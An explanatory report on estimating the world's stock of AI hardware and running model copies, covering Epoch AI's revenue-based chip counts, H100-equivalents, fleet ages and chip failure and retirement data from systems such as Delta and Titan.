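# How the stock of AI hardware and deployed models changes over time

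## What is being counted: hardware, released models and running copies

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants run on specialised computer chips, most of which sit in large data centres. The number of these chips in use limits how much AI the world can develop and run. It rises when owners install new chips and falls when they withdraw old ones. Estimating how much AI the world could run in 2030, or how quickly a rule about new chips would take effect, has to start with a count of the chips in use.

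"How much AI there is" can mean the chips in service, the distinct models available for use, or the running copies of those models, and forecasters often shift between these meanings. A model is the trained program itself, a large file of numbers (called parameters or weights) that a developer produces once and can then copy. A running copy is one instance of a model at work on some hardware. A chip stays in its rack for years, while a developer can publish a model in an afternoon and an operator can start or stop a copy in minutes.

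### Stocks and flows

An amount that exists at a given moment is a stock; an amount that arrives or leaves over a period is a flow. The stock of AI hardware in service is the installed base. The hardware that enters service in a year is the inflow, and the hardware that leaves service for good is that year's retirements. One equation ties them together:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + inflow

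With K for the installed base, I for the inflow and δ (delta) for the retirement rate, meaning the share of the installed base that leaves service per year, it becomes

K(t+1) = (1 − δ) × K(t) + I(t)

Statistical offices have long estimated national stocks of machinery and buildings by adding up past investment and subtracting whatever has reached the end of its service. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a handbook for those offices, describes this procedure as the perpetual inventory method.

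As an invented example, suppose the world starts with 1,000 units of hardware. Each year owners retire 20% of the opening stock, and they install 1,000 new units in year 1, 2,000 in year 2 and 4,000 in year 3. In year 1 they retire 200 units, so the stock ends the year at 1,800. In year 2 they retire 360, and the stock grows to 3,440. In year 3 they retire 688, and it reaches 6,752.

The same history looks different with the stock split into vintages, a vintage being all the hardware that entered service in the same period.

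| Vintage | Start | End of year 1 | End of year 2 | End of year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older chips | 1,000 | 800 | 640 | 512 |
| Year 1 | – | 1,000 | 800 | 640 |
| Year 2 | – | – | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Year 3 | – | – | – | 4,000 |
| Installed base | 1,000 | 1,800 | 3,440 | 6,752 |

Retirements removed 1,248 units over three years. Without them, the stock would have reached 8,000. A fairly high retirement rate of 20% therefore makes the stock only 16% smaller, because most of the hardware is young. The replacement share, the part of inflow that only makes up for retirements, falls from 20% in year 1 to 17% in year 3 because purchases grow faster than the stock that needs replacing. The other number that matters is g, the continuous yearly growth rate of inflow. If inflow doubles each year, g = 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and if it triples, g = 1.10.

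Real growth has been at least as fast as in the example. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If so, about two thirds of the capacity at the end of 2025 had been added that year.

Taking a constant 20% from every vintage is a simplification. Few owners scrap a chip in its first year, and OECD statisticians prefer bell-shaped patterns in which retirements start slowly, peak around the average life and tail off. Their worked table adds up 16 vintages, counting the newest in full and the oldest at 0.6% of its original size. The difference matters little while the stock is growing quickly, for the reason just given.

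The value of δ also depends on what it covers. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the balance equation in continuous form and sets δ at about 30% a year to cover both worn-out hardware and obsolescence. That seems high for a count of machines, because obsolescence mostly lowers a chip's value. It can also lead owners to retire a chip sooner, but an outdated chip that is still running remains part of the stock.

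### When a chip counts, and for how much

A chip joins the installed base when it starts running, some time after it is sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database covering Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, aims to count chips when they are delivered, whether or not they have been switched on, and does not subtract retired chips. Its total is therefore the sum of past deliveries, which was more than 15 million H100-equivalents (a unit explained below) when Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* appeared. Both simplifications push the total above the true installed base, though probably not by much. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) give an example of the delay. In early January 2026 they were confident that Amazon had obtained a million of its Trainium2 chips for one site in Indiana, but could not confirm that all of them were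 running.

When a company sells its old chips to another company, the chips are not retired and the world's stock does not change. OECD guidance also separates retirement from second-hand sale, but it treats an exported machine as retired because the machine has left the nation's stock. A world count should drop that rule, since a chip that moves from Texas to Malaysia is still running.

A recent chip may do several times the work of an old one, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated performance. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert a count of chips, Epoch AI divides the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI, by the H100's rate and multiplies by the number of chips. By this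 measure, one Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s, and it takes about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to equal one H100.

These ratings are theoretical. Chips also differ in how much memory they have and how fast they can read it, so two fleets with the same total may serve users at quite different speeds. Epoch AI regards the conversion as most accurate for developing models, where arithmetic tends to be what limits speed.

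The growth rate also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Measured in H100-equivalents, the fleet quadrupled each year, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calculates those figures by adding up the chips OpenAI gained each year. OpenAI rents most of its chips on long contracts and keeps them for years, so each year's additions should resemble what Nvidia sold that year.

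### How long a chip lasts

People who argue about the life of an AI chip are often arguing about different quantities.

Service life is the time from a chip's installation to its final withdrawal from use by any owner. The balance equation should use this measure of a chip's life. The OECD manual warns that surveys of firms can underestimate service life, because a firm may report the date it sold a machine, which another owner may then use for years.

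Economic life is the time during which running a chip earns more than the costs its owner could avoid by switching it off, mainly electricity. Even if the chip doesn't physically change, a cheaper and faster successor shortens its economic life, while a shortage of computing power lengthens it. Economic life usually determines service life, and OECD statisticians define an asset's service life in economic terms. The distinction is still useful for chips because an owner may be slow to switch off a machine that is no longer profitable to run.

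Accounting life is the period over which a company spreads a chip's purchase cost in its accounts. In an example from *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026), a $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses as depreciation if its accounting life is four years, and $5,000 a year if it is eight. Meta lengthened the accounting life of most of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026), citing the company's annual filing, reports that this cut Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion. The accounting change did not by itself keep any chip running longer. Feeley also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as expecting to keep using chips for a while after the company has fully written them off.

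Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, offer some evidence of how far a chip's time in service can differ from its life in company accounts. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) reports that Google's cloud business shut down its last Nvidia P100 chips nine years after the model's launch, and that Microsoft's withdrew the V100 after eight. Company accounts assume about six years. Those ages run from the product's launch, so many individual chips must have served for less time, though some may have gone to a second owner. The retired chips still worked, but Rajgopal argues that this does not prove the accounts right; a chip can run at full speed and earn a small fraction of what it once did.

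### Models and their copies

Developers use chips both to make models and to run them. Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, by adjusting them repeatedly using a large amount of data. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. *GATE* distinguishes training, which is a fixed cost, from inference, whose costs recur with every use. Once a model is trained, anyone who holds the weights can copy them to any number of machines without training it again.

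Hardware therefore limits running copies in a way that it does not limit models. As a first approximation,

running copies = chips in service × share used for inference ÷ chips per copy

Let each unit in the example above be a thousand H100-equivalents, so that the stock after three years is 6.75 million. If half of it does inference and each copy needs eight H100-equivalents, the world can run about 422,000 copies at once. The half is a realistic figure for at least one company: Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, with a larger part going to research the year before. A forecaster who turned all of OpenAI's chips into running copies would get a total twice too high. (Copies are themselves a rough measure, since one copy can serve many users at the same time.)

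Now suppose a developer releases a new model that does the same work on four H100-equivalents per copy. Operators can load its weights onto the machines they already have. By the next morning, they may have replaced the old model's copies with some 844,000 copies of the new one, without installing or retiring any chips. In *GATE*'s equations, better hardware improves only the chips that owners buy from then on, while better software improves the whole existing stock. Effective capacity is the installed hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so it can rise quickly even when the installed base does not change.

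The number of available models grows with each release, but whether it can shrink depends on who holds the weights. Users reach a hosted model through its provider, who keeps the weights and can withdraw the model, ending all its running copies. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it. Even if the developer removes the file from its website and most users move to newer models, copies remain on other people's disks. An open-weight model with no running copies is therefore still available, and someone with enough chips can start it again years later.

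In forecasting risk, the right total to forecast depends on how the harm arises. A risk's exposure is the quantity it is assumed to grow with, and its hazard is the expected number of harmful events per unit of time. If harm comes from mistakes during use, hours of inference are a sensible exposure, and withdrawing a bad model removes its contribution at once. If harm comes from someone privately modifying a dangerous open-weight model, the release is the event to count, and withdrawing the model later does little to reduce the risk.

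### Why turnover matters

The balance equation is useful when the flow of new chips changes. Suppose a war, a ban or a financial crash stopped all purchases at the end of year 3 in the example. The stock of hardware available to run AI would then shrink by a fraction δ each year. After three years, 51% of it would remain at a retirement rate of 20%, 73% at 10%, and only 34% at *GATE*'s 30%. The retirement rate, which barely affected the stock while purchases were doubling, would now determine how fast it shrinks.

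Even if no new chips arrive, effective capacity grows as long as software efficiency rises faster than hardware retires. Studies that *GATE* cites found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. At the slow end of that range, software efficiency would multiply almost fivefold in three years, and the surviving 51% of the hardware would have about 2.4 times the effective capacity of the original stock. This estimate may be too high, because the measurements concern training, and inference may not improve at the same pace. Researchers would also need chips from a shrinking supply to run the experiments that produce better software.

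The other practical question is how soon a feature found only in new chips would cover most of the stock. A security feature, such as a circuit that lets an inspector check where a chip is, might be built into every new chip from year 2 onwards but be impossible to add to older ones. In the example, chips with the feature would make up 58% of the installed base by the end of year 2 and 83% by the end of year 3. Growth in the stock accounts for most of this coverage, which would still have reached 75% by the end of year 3 if no chips had been retired. If purchases only replaced retirements, at the same rate of 20% a year, coverage would not pass half until the feature's fourth year.

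However, high coverage can still leave many chips without the feature. At the end of year 3 there are 1,152 such units, more than the entire stock at the start. If an actor who wants to avoid inspection needs only a few of them, the relevant figure is how long the older chips stay in service, not the 83% coverage.

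## Estimating how much AI hardware enters service

Chip makers rarely say how many AI chips they sell, but they do publish their revenue. An analyst who knows roughly what a chip costs can estimate the number sold by dividing revenue by price. Epoch AI built much of its chip sales dataset this way.

### From revenue to chips

For each type of chip, the calculation is

chips sold = hardware revenue × that type's share of revenue ÷ average price

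Multiplying each result by the chip's rating in H100-equivalents and adding up all the types gives the inflow.

Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the computing power in the dataset and discloses more than its rivals. Epoch AI starts with the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division, then subtracts networking equipment (15–20% of the total in recent years) and a few per cent for software and cloud services. Nvidia's comments to investors give a rough split between products, and the prices come from press reports and analysts. The table shows Epoch AI's median estimates for Nvidia in the third quarter of 2025. Spending in the table is the number of chips times a reference price, so it will not exactly match Nvidia's accounts.

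| Chip | Spending | Price | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1 | 127,000 |
| H20 | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 |
| Total | $39.5 billion | – | 1,032,000 | – | 2,373,000 |

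The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the H100 and H200 to the older Hopper generation. The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules on sales to China. At these prices, a billion dollars buys about 59,000 H100-equivalents if spent on B300s, 40,000 if spent on H100s and only 12,500 if spent on H20s, so the split between products matters a great deal. In the first quarter of 2025, H20s made up 30% of the Nvidia chips in the table but 3% of their computing capacity.

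The prices in the table are less certain than they look. Press reports in 2024 put the price of an H100 between $20,000 and $40,000, and some of the higher figures may include part of the server. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the company had earned $100 billion from four million Hopper chips outside China, or $25,000 each. However, Epoch AI estimates Hopper's share of Nvidia's reported revenue at about $126 billion, which suggests a price closer to $30,000. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024.

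### Chips that companies design for themselves

Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centres, so estimates can't start from their chip sales. Google buys its chips, known as TPUs, from Broadcom, which manages their production. In 2025 Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking, with about 65%, or $13 billion, coming from custom chips. Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion of the custom-chip revenue to Google.

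Nobody publishes the price of a TPU either. To estimate it, the analysts add up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allow for Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

The analysts think Broadcom earns a margin of roughly 60%, so a TPU that costs $1,000 to make would sell for about $2,500. Their median price estimate is $4,100 for the TPU v6e and $12,000 for the newer v7.

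Getting the mix of v6e and v7 TPUs wrong would change the estimated number of chips much more than their total computing power. If Google had spent the whole $12 billion on v6e chips, it would have received about 2.9 million of them, compared with one million v7s. Those purchases would provide 2.7 million and 2.3 million H100-equivalents respectively, because the v7 is faster as well as more expensive. An error in the share of v5p chips would matter more, because each costs $6,000 and provides under half an H100-equivalent, so $12 billion would have bought only about 0.9 million H100-equivalents.

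The evidence for other makers is more varied. AMD said that its AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024, which allows a calculation like the one for Nvidia. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, disclosed the number of units it sold in 2025. After excluding small chips for other uses, Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 AI chips, or some 29,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI now relies mainly on a company statement for Amazon and combines outside analysts' estimates for Huawei. It leaves out chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, which it believes make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

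### Carrying the uncertainty through

Each of these inputs could be wrong, and the errors combine. For Google and AMD, Epoch AI accounts for this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the number of chips many times, each time picking a value for each uncertain input from its plausible range. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the credible interval.

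Most of the intervals in the dataset span a factor of about two, but their width depends on the available evidence. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI gives a range of 461,000 to 638,000 for Nvidia's B300 and 24,000 to 78,000 for Google's v7, which was just entering production.

An analyst can't get an interval for the total by adding up the low ends and the high ends of the intervals for each chip, because the errors are related. If the analyst assigns too much of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, too little is left for Blackwell, so the two errors partly cancel. Misjudging how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from servers would instead push the counts for every Nvidia chip in the same direction.

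I would not read the intervals as covering everything that could go wrong, either.

A simulation's interval covers only the uncertainties that its makers included. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips would equal less than 160,000 H100-equivalents, far below that interval. Epoch AI's analysts suspect that the department counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, but they are not sure.

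### The current stock and its growth

The January 2026 total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents is out of date. Epoch AI's later documentation puts cumulative sales at about 20 million, more than 10 million of them in 2025. Part of the increase comes from late-2025 sales missing from the January total, which used Nvidia data ending in October 2025.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, computing capacity then grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The January table, corrected for a later revision to Amazon's figures, gives a little over 12 million H100-equivalents for mid-2025. Multiplying the two suggests a total of roughly 32 million in mid-2026, though other revisions may have changed the starting point.

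The growth rate of inflow has also fallen. Epoch AI first fitted a single trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found that they grew 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026, it separated the 2023 surge, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold, from the period since 2024, when they have grown about 2.5 times a year. The newer rate is equivalent to g = 0.92, or doubling every nine months. A forecaster who kept using the older rate would overestimate inflow three years ahead by a factor of 2.3.

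Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to two million H100-equivalents.

The growth comes from both higher spending and better chips. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala calculates that since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year, after inflation. If inflow grows 2.5-fold a year, spending must be growing by nearly 70% a year. Forecasting the two rates separately helps if spending growth and chip improvement seem likely to slow at different times.

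Sales figures don't show where the chips end up or who controls them, so Epoch AI keeps separate databases of owners and users. It estimates from customs records and domestic production that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

### Choices that change the total

Epoch AI bases its ratings on 8-bit operations because AI companies now commonly use them. It argues that the choice of precision seldom matters, since most chips run twice as fast when the number of bits is halved, which leaves their speed relative to an H100 unchanged. Judging by reported speeds, Cambricon's main chip is an exception. It is equal to 0.26 of an H100 at 8-bit precision but would be equal to about 0.35 at 16-bit.

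Leaving memory out of the rating matters more. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, but both count as one H100-equivalent. The B300 also has the same rating as the B200 in the table above, although buyers pay $6,000 more for it, probably mostly for extra memory.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, a measure that takes memory into account. iXBT.com's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the index as an estimate of how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model carries out long, multi-step tasks. Each request has 262,000 tokens (small pieces of text) already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, so the result depends on memory size, memory speed and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. On this measure, a GB300, a B300 installed in one of Nvidia's integrated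 systems, is worth eight H200s, compared with about two and a half in H100-equivalents.

Growth is also faster by the new measure. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the stock's capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), compared with 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations. Blackwell chips provided 73% of capacity by the new measure and 50% by 8-bit operations. In a test with one model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the speed that the index predicted. The 4.6-fold estimate still holds if older chips fall equally short, but it is too high if they come closer to their predicted speeds. The jump is unlikely to repeat soon, because moving from the GB300 to its Rubin successor should bring a 2.2-fold gain rather than an eightfold one.

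The delay between sale and use can matter more than retirements when the stock is growing this fast. In the January table, cumulative sales rise from 12.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of June 2025 to 16.5 million at the end of September. If every chip entered service three months after it was sold, the capacity running at the end of September would have been 24% below the sales total.

Old chips make less difference to the total. Those sold in 2022 and 2023 make up under 10% of the September total for computing power, though 16% of the number of chips. In Epoch AI's longer series for Nvidia, older generations similarly fall below half of cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction.

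### Rebuilding one company's fleet

Some questions, such as how soon a company will need to replace its hardware, depend on the age of that company's fleet. Rajgopal estimated the age of Meta's fleet from public data to see how much an outsider could learn. He chose Meta because it does not rent computing power to other companies, which makes its figures easier to interpret, and because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals. All his assumptions are in a public spreadsheet, so readers can change them and see how the result changes.

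The basic arithmetic of a fleet's age is simple. Multiply the age of each vintage by its size, add up the results and divide by the size of the fleet. Applied to the January table for the whole world, and assuming that owners had retired nothing, this gives an average age of 1.1 years per chip at the end of September 2025. Weighted by computing capacity, the average is only 0.8 years, because the newest chips are the most powerful. (Both figures leave out chips sold before 2022, which would raise the averages a little.)

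The choice of weights would also matter for Meta. In March 2026 the company disclosed that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips. Epoch AI believes most are older versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. These chips could considerably change the average age per chip while barely affecting the average weighted by capacity.

Even an accurate age for a company's chips doesn't show what they are still worth. Rajgopal points out that outsiders cannot see what a chip earns inside the company, which depends on managers' forecasts and on software, data and staff as well as the hardware. Prices for used chips offer some outside evidence, but the market is thin, and Meta never sells its chips. Companies also don't disclose what it would cost to replace their old capacity with new equipment. A company may therefore have a young fleet because it replaces chips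 quickly, even if the old ones still had value.

### Checking the estimates

Company disclosures provide the most direct test of these estimates. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper and six million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so the second figure is three million chips by the usual count. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The overestimate for Hopper partly offsets the underestimate for Blackwell, and the model's total in H100-equivalents is about 7% below Nvidia's.

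Amazon's total was harder to estimate. In January 2026, You and colleagues estimated from satellite images and company statements that two large sites held about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. They guessed that this was about half of the total, which they therefore put at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. A month later, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, well below that range. Epoch AI has since lowered its figure for the two sites to about one million, which is roughly 70% of Amazon's total rather than half.

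Morgan Stanley had better evidence at the time. It had used data on chip packaging to forecast production of 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, but You and colleagues thought this was too low. Amazon's share of the world total is small, so the correction removes only about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or 4% of the total in the January table.

Counting chips site by site avoids guessing prices. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) takes this approach, using public data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Such a count gives a minimum because some sites are missed, and the Amazon case shows how much the estimated total can depend on the allowance made for them.

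Another approach is to estimate how many chips users need. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated that China's AI services and model training required at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of China's AI chips were operating at any moment. He reached almost the same total as Aqib Zakaria, whose result he had not seen. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access to chips abroad, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

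Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for that last assumption, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and he acknowledges that both could be wrong and match by coincidence.

Electricity use gives a rougher check on the world total. Epoch AI calculated that the chips in its January release would draw over 10 gigawatts, and it estimates that a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips alone. Data centres running those chips would therefore use more than 20 gigawatts, and those running the 32 million H100-equivalents of mid-2026 would use perhaps 35 to 45 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page puts the actual draw in July 2026 at "tens of gigawatts". The figures are compatible, but that range is too wide to rule out a large error. The check is also independent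 only if the power estimate was not derived from chip sales.

The same rule works better for a single site. A data centre that draws one gigawatt has about half a gigawatt for its chips. That could power some 360,000 B300s at 1,400 watts each, which amount to 900,000 H100-equivalents, or about 710,000 H100s at 700 watts each. An analyst who knows a site's power supply can therefore rule out very large chip counts, but needs to know which chips it uses to estimate its computing capacity closely.

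## Estimating how long AI chips stay in service

Companies announce new AI chips far more readily than they report scrapping old ones. To estimate how much of today's hardware will still be running in five years, a forecaster has to assume what share of a batch of chips remains in service at each age, then check that assumption against scattered evidence from failures, closures and company accounts.

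### Three survival assumptions

A survival function, S(t), gives the share of a batch still in service t years after installation. Forecasters usually choose one of three forms.

The simplest is the constant retirement rate δ from the balance equation:

S(t) = (1 − δ)^t

If chips retire at a constant annual rate δ, a seven-year-old chip is as likely as a new one to last another year. The average life is −1 ÷ ln(1 − δ) years, so a retirement rate of 20% means an average of 4.5 years.

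A fixed life keeps every chip running for exactly L years and then retires the whole batch:

S(t) = 1 up to age L, and 0 afterwards

An owner who clears out an entire data hall at once comes close to this.

The Weibull curve, which engineers often use for equipment lifetimes, lets the risk of retirement change with age:

S(t) = exp(−(t ÷ η)^k)

Here η (eta) sets the timescale, since 37% of the chips remain in service at age η whatever the value of k. The retirement rate among chips of age t is (k ÷ η) × (t ÷ η)^(k−1). This rate is constant if k = 1, falls with age if k < 1 and rises with age if k > 1. If k is very large, nearly all the chips are retired within a short period, much as if they all had the same fixed life.

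The table follows 1,000 chips with an average life of six years under each assumption. The constant rate is 15.4% a year, and the Weibull curve has k = 3 and η = 6.72.

| End of year | Constant rate | Fixed life | Weibull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 846 | 1,000 | 997 |
| 2 | 717 | 1,000 | 974 |
| 3 | 607 | 1,000 | 915 |
| 4 | 513 | 1,000 | 810 |
| 5 | 435 | 1,000 | 662 |
| 6 | 368 | 0 | 491 |
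| 8 | 264 | 0 | 185 |
| 10 | 189 | 0 | 37 |

Each of the three batches provides 6,000 chip-years of service, but at different times. After three years, 393 chips are out of service under the constant rate and only 85 under the Weibull curve. After ten years, 189 chips are still running under the constant rate, five times as many as under the Weibull curve. The average life alone is therefore not enough to estimate how many chips are running in a particular year.

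Chips leave service because they break or because their owners withdraw them. If the two causes are independent, the share still running is the share that hasn't broken multiplied by the share that owners haven't withdrawn. With failures at 1% a year, 94% of chips would still work after six years, so owners' decisions would account for most of the decline in the share still running.

Turyshev (2026) separates the causes in this way when modelling data centres in space in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*. His reference design needs about 70 repairs or replacements of failed and worn-out parts per megawatt each year, compared with 323 to 349 planned upgrades. These numbers follow from his assumptions about many kinds of component, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about chips on the ground.

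### How often chips fail

One estimate, that about 9% of AI chips fail each year, is based on Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes about 78% of them to hardware. TrendForce, a market research firm, repeated a calculation by the news site Tom's Hardware that counts 148 interruptions blamed on the chips or the links between them and 72 blamed on the chips' memory. Those 220 interruptions are equal to 1.3% of the number of chips in 54 days, or 9% a year. Tom's Hardware multiplied by three to get 27% over three years.

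The calculation counts every interruption as a permanent chip failure, but engineers can often restart a machine and keep using the same chip, and one faulty machine can interrupt a job several times.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that numerical errors on seven machines caused 37 interruptions in a later Meta training job on about 32,000 chips, so the number of interruptions can far exceed the number of faulty machines. The job averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 if each of its servers held eight chips. Faulty processing on the chips themselves was once the leading cause of interruptions, but it fell to fourth, at 7.4%, after Meta's engineers fixed particular faults and began isolating malfunctioning chips quickly.

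According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters. At those rates, IBM would lose 22–46% of its fleet a year only if every failure meant a scrapped chip. Many of the failures instead needed a repair by the supplier, and the percentage may refer to servers or other parts.

To estimate physical retirements, an analyst needs a count of chips that operators replaced. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) gives such a count for Delta, a computing system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. It covers two successive generations of Nvidia's AI chips, which are graphics processing units (GPUs), the A100 and the newer H100. Operators replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s with memory faults.

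| | A100 | H100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Chip-years | 1,099 | 243 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Chips replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacements per year | 0.36% | 0.82% |
| 95% interval | 0.1–0.9% | 0.1–3.0% |

The yearly rates are replacements divided by chip-years, and the intervals treat replacements as independent random events. Delta's data supports the claim that operators replace under 1% of chips a year, though with only two H100s replaced, it can't rule out a rate of 3% for H100s. The A100s logged about 3,700 critical errors for every chip replaced, which suggests that error counts can be a very misleading guide to how often chips are replaced.

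Delta's chips also ran under easier conditions than many. The A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and the H100s 41%, and liquid cooling kept their average temperatures at or below 40°C. Heavier use may wear chips out faster. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) covers 11 months of operation at two Meta research clusters. One had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the other 2.34, and engineers swapped chips about three times as often on the first. The researchers suspected that its workloads taxed the chips more heavily. They did not publish the number of chips swapped, so the comparison doesn't give a value for δ.

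Recorded failure rates also depend on how thoroughly operators check for faults. On the busier Meta cluster, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days over the year. Some of the increases followed the introduction of new automatic health checks, which found faults that had probably existed already.

The replacement rates for Delta leave out the period before it opened to users. An earlier paper on the same system, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), reports that memory faults affected at least six of 848 chips during testing. Operators probably replaced those six, which are 0.7% of the chips, equal to about two years of A100 replacements at the rate after opening. A forecaster who counts chips from delivery should include these early losses.

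The pattern of errors on Delta fits a bathtub curve, in which the failure rate starts high, drops to a low level for most of a product's life and rises again as the product wears out. Critical errors came every 0.15 hours across the system during testing and every 1.4 hours once it was in operation. Cui and colleagues found no clear trend during operation. A constant failure rate therefore looks reasonable for the first two and a half years of operation, but wear may not have set in by then. A single Weibull curve can't describe the whole bathtub curve, because its failure rate can't both fall and rise.

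### Survival records from an older supercomputer

Averaging the ages of failed chips is a poor way to estimate how long chips last, because it leaves out the chips that are still running. The four A100s that failed on Delta did so within 895 days of operation, so they lasted less than two and a half years on average. But the other 99% of Delta's A100s were still running, and nobody knows how long they will last.

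Statisticians call those running chips censored, meaning that observation stopped before they failed. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to handle them, divides the failures at each age by the number of chips still under observation at that age. It then multiplies the surviving shares together:

S(t) = (1 − d₁ ÷ n₁) × (1 − d₂ ÷ n₂) × …

where d is the number of failures at a given age and n the number of chips that reached it under observation. A chip that is still running counts in n up to its present age.

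The largest public record of this kind comes from Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 until the summer of 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses first failures among Titan's 19,319 chips. For 3,093 chips, the first failure was a memory error that the hardware could not correct, and for 1,127 it was a loss of contact with the server. These failures affected 22% of the chips in nearly seven years, which would be between 3% and 4% a year if operators had monitored every chip throughout.

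Titan's failure rate is much higher than Delta's, but it is hard to apply to modern chips because one poor component and uneven cooling can raise the rate for a whole fleet. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) links both kinds of failure to faulty resistors on the circuit boards, which often led operators to replace the chip. Chips near the top of a cabinet also had lower survival rates than those near the bottom, and earlier research had linked such differences to heat.

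When Titan's operators shut it down, about 15,000 of its chips had never had either kind of failure. Most of the machine's hardware left service together because of a decision about the whole system, which matches the fixed-life assumption.

### When owners withdraw working chips

Zeoli reported closing dates nine years after launch for Google's P100s and eight years after launch for Microsoft's V100s, which offer some evidence about such decisions. A P100 that Google installed two years after launch and kept until the closing date would have served for seven years. The companies may have retired other chips sooner, since the closing dates apply only to the last ones in service.

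*What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro, who wrote that Google was still running seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. They did not say how many of the original chips remained. The remaining TPUs could all be fully used even if Google had scrapped most of the batch, so the report shows that chips can stay in service that long, but not how long they last on average.

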